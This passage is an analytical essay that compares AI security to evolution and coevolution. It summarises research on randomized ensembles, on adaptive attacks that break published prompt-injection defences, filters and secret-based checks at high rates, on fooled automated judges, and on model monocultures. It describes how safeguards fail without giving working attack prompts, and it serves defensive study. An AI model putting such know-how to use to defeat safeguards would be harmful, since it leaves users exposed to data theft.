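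Defenders that choose at random have done worse in experiments than in theory. Pinot and colleagues trained a second classifier on attacks against a first and chose between them at random. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the pair was 55 per cent accurate under attack, compared with 42 per cent for ordinary adversarial training. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, then tested such pairs with an attack designed for random ensembles. One pair's accuracy fell from 61.1 per cent under the earlier attack to 40.7 per cent under the new one, below the 45.7 per cent of a single adversarially trained model. The pairs also did worse than single models in all five network designs tested.

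The earlier attack was based on the average loss of the two classifiers, which can amount to attacking an imaginary classifier between them. It could therefore miss input changes that would fool one of the real classifiers.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three models that closely resemble the defenders in the table. Each was about 87 per cent accurate under attacks made for the other two and failed completely under attacks made for itself. These results suggest that choosing among them at random should give an accuracy above 50 per cent under attack. The measured accuracy was 43.4 per cent under the earlier attack and 14.9 per cent under the new one, because an attacker can often find a change that fools several models at once. However, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives conditions under which random ensembles can work and reports a training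 method that produced robust ones.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

For a developer whose product nobody has specifically targeted, new attacks may well resemble random changes in the fitness landscape, because people copy jailbreaks from forums without knowing which guardrails the product has.

The premise fails when an attacker targets a particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and adapted their attacks to each one. They used automated search, reinforcement learning and an online competition with more than 500 participants.

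| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of the adapted automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% for each |
| Training on existing attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | Up to 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

One model trained to resist prompt injection let through 2 per cent of a standard, fixed set of attacks but 96 per cent of the adapted ones. Against one defence that relies on a secret, automated search succeeded 76 per cent of the time without any information about how the defence worked, and 95 per cent of the time with full information. On a selection of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

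These figures show that the defences could be broken, but not how easily. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computation and did not study how little they needed. They tested different defences on different benchmarks, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. They also accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. The defences date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be stronger.

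The defences trained on existing attacks are the closest to this analogy, and they failed as thoroughly as the rest. Nasr and colleagues compare this to image classifiers, where training against a fixed collection of attacks does not hold up, but training that keeps searching for new attacks on the current model gives real robustness to the kinds of attack it searches for. OpenAI's later self-play training with GPT-Red searches in this way. GPT-5.6's resistance to fresh attacks by GPT-Red is therefore better evidence of robustness than its perfect score on attacks from an earlier competition, whose entrants could not adapt their attacks to the new model. By the same standard, the high scores of Sangfor's guardrail on published jailbreaks are little evidence that it would withstand an attacker who studies it.

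### Would parasites be a better model?

Parasites respond to their hosts, so host–parasite coevolution is an obvious replacement for random redrawings. Kouyos and colleagues find it hard to imagine any environmental change as fast, consistent and profound as the change a coevolving parasite causes. In one version of their model, the parasites move second. They adapt to the hosts for several parasite generations before they do serious harm, much as attackers may study a newly released AI model before they exploit it.

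In the turn-taking version, the cycles that make recombination useful tended to die away, so replacing random change with an enemy that responds does not guarantee recombination a lasting advantage.

The outcome also depends on how specialised the attacks are. In the matching-allele model, they are highly specialised. Kouyos and colleagues left out the gene-for-gene model, developed for plants and their diseases, because it is already known to select against recombination in general. In that model, a parasite with enough of the right genes can infect every host, so a host can't escape by having a rare genotype or a new combination of old defences. The AI counterpart would be a jailbreak that works on every model.

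There is some reason to expect attacks to specialise in particular defenders. GPT-Red's attacks on one defender often failed against others. Pinot and colleagues proved that, when an attacker is penalised for changing the input, an attack that works on every classifier is never the best attack on any one of them. But a less than optimal attack can still do all the damage the attacker wants.

A responsive enemy also complicates the prediction about pace. In the 2014 simulations, the experimenter chooses the reset interval $T_r$. With parasites, the pace of change depends partly on the hosts, since a host population that changes quickly gives its parasites something new to adapt to. Similarly, a developer who updates a model more often may prompt attackers to look for new methods sooner, so there may be no independent pace of attack for the developer to match the mixing to.

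Human attackers also have advantages that parasites lack. Parasites mutate at random, and most of their mutations are useless. An attacker can read the paper that describes a defence, copy a method that worked elsewhere, and test it privately before using it. So coevolution describes the changing environment better than random redrawings do, but parasites are still weaker adversaries than people. Coevolution also does not solve the problem with averages, because a host species can lose many of its members to disease and still prosper.

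### Old attacks and failed models

A developer might hope that a model can lose its defenses against old attacks without harm, as the simulated populations lose their adaptations to past environments. Other parts of the system may already block those attacks, and a model that doesn't have to resist them may do better against current ones, as sometimes happened in Dai and colleagues' experiments.

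The attacker decides which attacks are current. Nasr and colleagues defeated recent defences by adapting existing ideas to each one, without inventing a fundamentally new kind of attack. An old idea can therefore return in a form that the developer has never seen, and even a model that retains what it learned from every stored example might be unprepared for it. Forgetting is also harmful in coevolution, because host–parasite cycles keep bringing back types of parasite that had become rare.

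The premise about failures is easier to defend. Nowak and colleagues note that selection quickly removes unfit recombinants, which then have no influence on later evolution. Developers can likewise discard bad models before release. Croce and colleagues could discard all but the best of their mixtures, and the bad ones harmed nobody. If testing shows that a merged model is unsafe, only some computation is wasted.

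This works only as well as the tests do, because a developer selects defences by their test results, which may not reflect their actual security. A developer who compared defences only on the standard prompt injections would have kept the model that let through 2 per cent of them, even though an adaptive attacker could beat it 96 per cent of the time. Automated judges are another source of error. Nasr and colleagues warn that these judges can be fooled, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.

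Failures that tests miss cause damage after release. Natural selection depends on such damage, because unfit individuals have to die or leave fewer offspring before their genotypes become rare. A genotype with half the fitness of the rest falls from 10 per cent of the population to under 0.1 per cent in seven generations, which is rapid, but the losses continue throughout that time. Losing one individual matters little in a population of 2,000, but a developer with one model and millions of users has no others to fall back on. Releasing a better version next month will not recover private data that an attacker has already stolen.

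### When everyone uses the same model

Parasites prosper by infecting common hosts, and attackers have a similar reason to prefer popular software. In 2003 the security specialist Dan Geer and six co-authors argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products had made the world's computers a monoculture, in which one flaw could bring down most of them at once. Critics replied that a single product is easier to maintain and lets defenders concentrate on examining and repairing it. An organisation that runs several products must keep all of them secure, since an intruder may need only one way in.

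Both sides are partly right, because the value of diversity depends on which kind of failure is worst. Suppose a million people use AI models, and each model has a 10 per cent chance each year of falling to a serious attack.

| | One model for everyone | Ten equally popular models that fail independently |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of users affected | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance that all users are affected | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
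| Chance that at least some users are affected | 10% | 65% |

Ten models are much better if the danger is that every hospital or bank loses its systems on the same day. They are worse if a successful attack on any one model is enough, as when someone wants instructions for a weapon and can get them from whichever model provides them. The average is the same in both columns, so it cannot be used to decide which is better.

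The independence in the table is also hard to achieve. Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen warn that firms with several AI providers can still suffer simultaneous failures, because the systems may share infrastructure, data and ways of making decisions (reported in Business Quarter, *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience*, 2026). Merged models built from Llama 2, for example, inherited weaknesses from their common starting point. If developers mixed all their defences with one another's, their products could become less varied, even if each one improved.

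If an attack costs $50,000 to develop and earns $1 per victim, it is profitable against a model with a million users but not against one with 20,000. Having few users protects a model only from attackers who want many victims. An attacker targeting a particular company will study whatever model that company uses.

The protection also shrinks as attacks get cheaper. If an attack costs $5,000, the model with 20,000 users becomes worth attacking, and AI is making at least one part of the work, finding flaws in ordinary software, easier to automate. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports a test in which the security company Echo had three AI models search the same open-source code. After duplicates and false alarms were removed, 121 potential flaws remained. Only one was found by all three models, and 100 were found by just one model. Each model found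 about 48 on average, so running all three gives attackers and defenders about two and a half times as many leads as running one.
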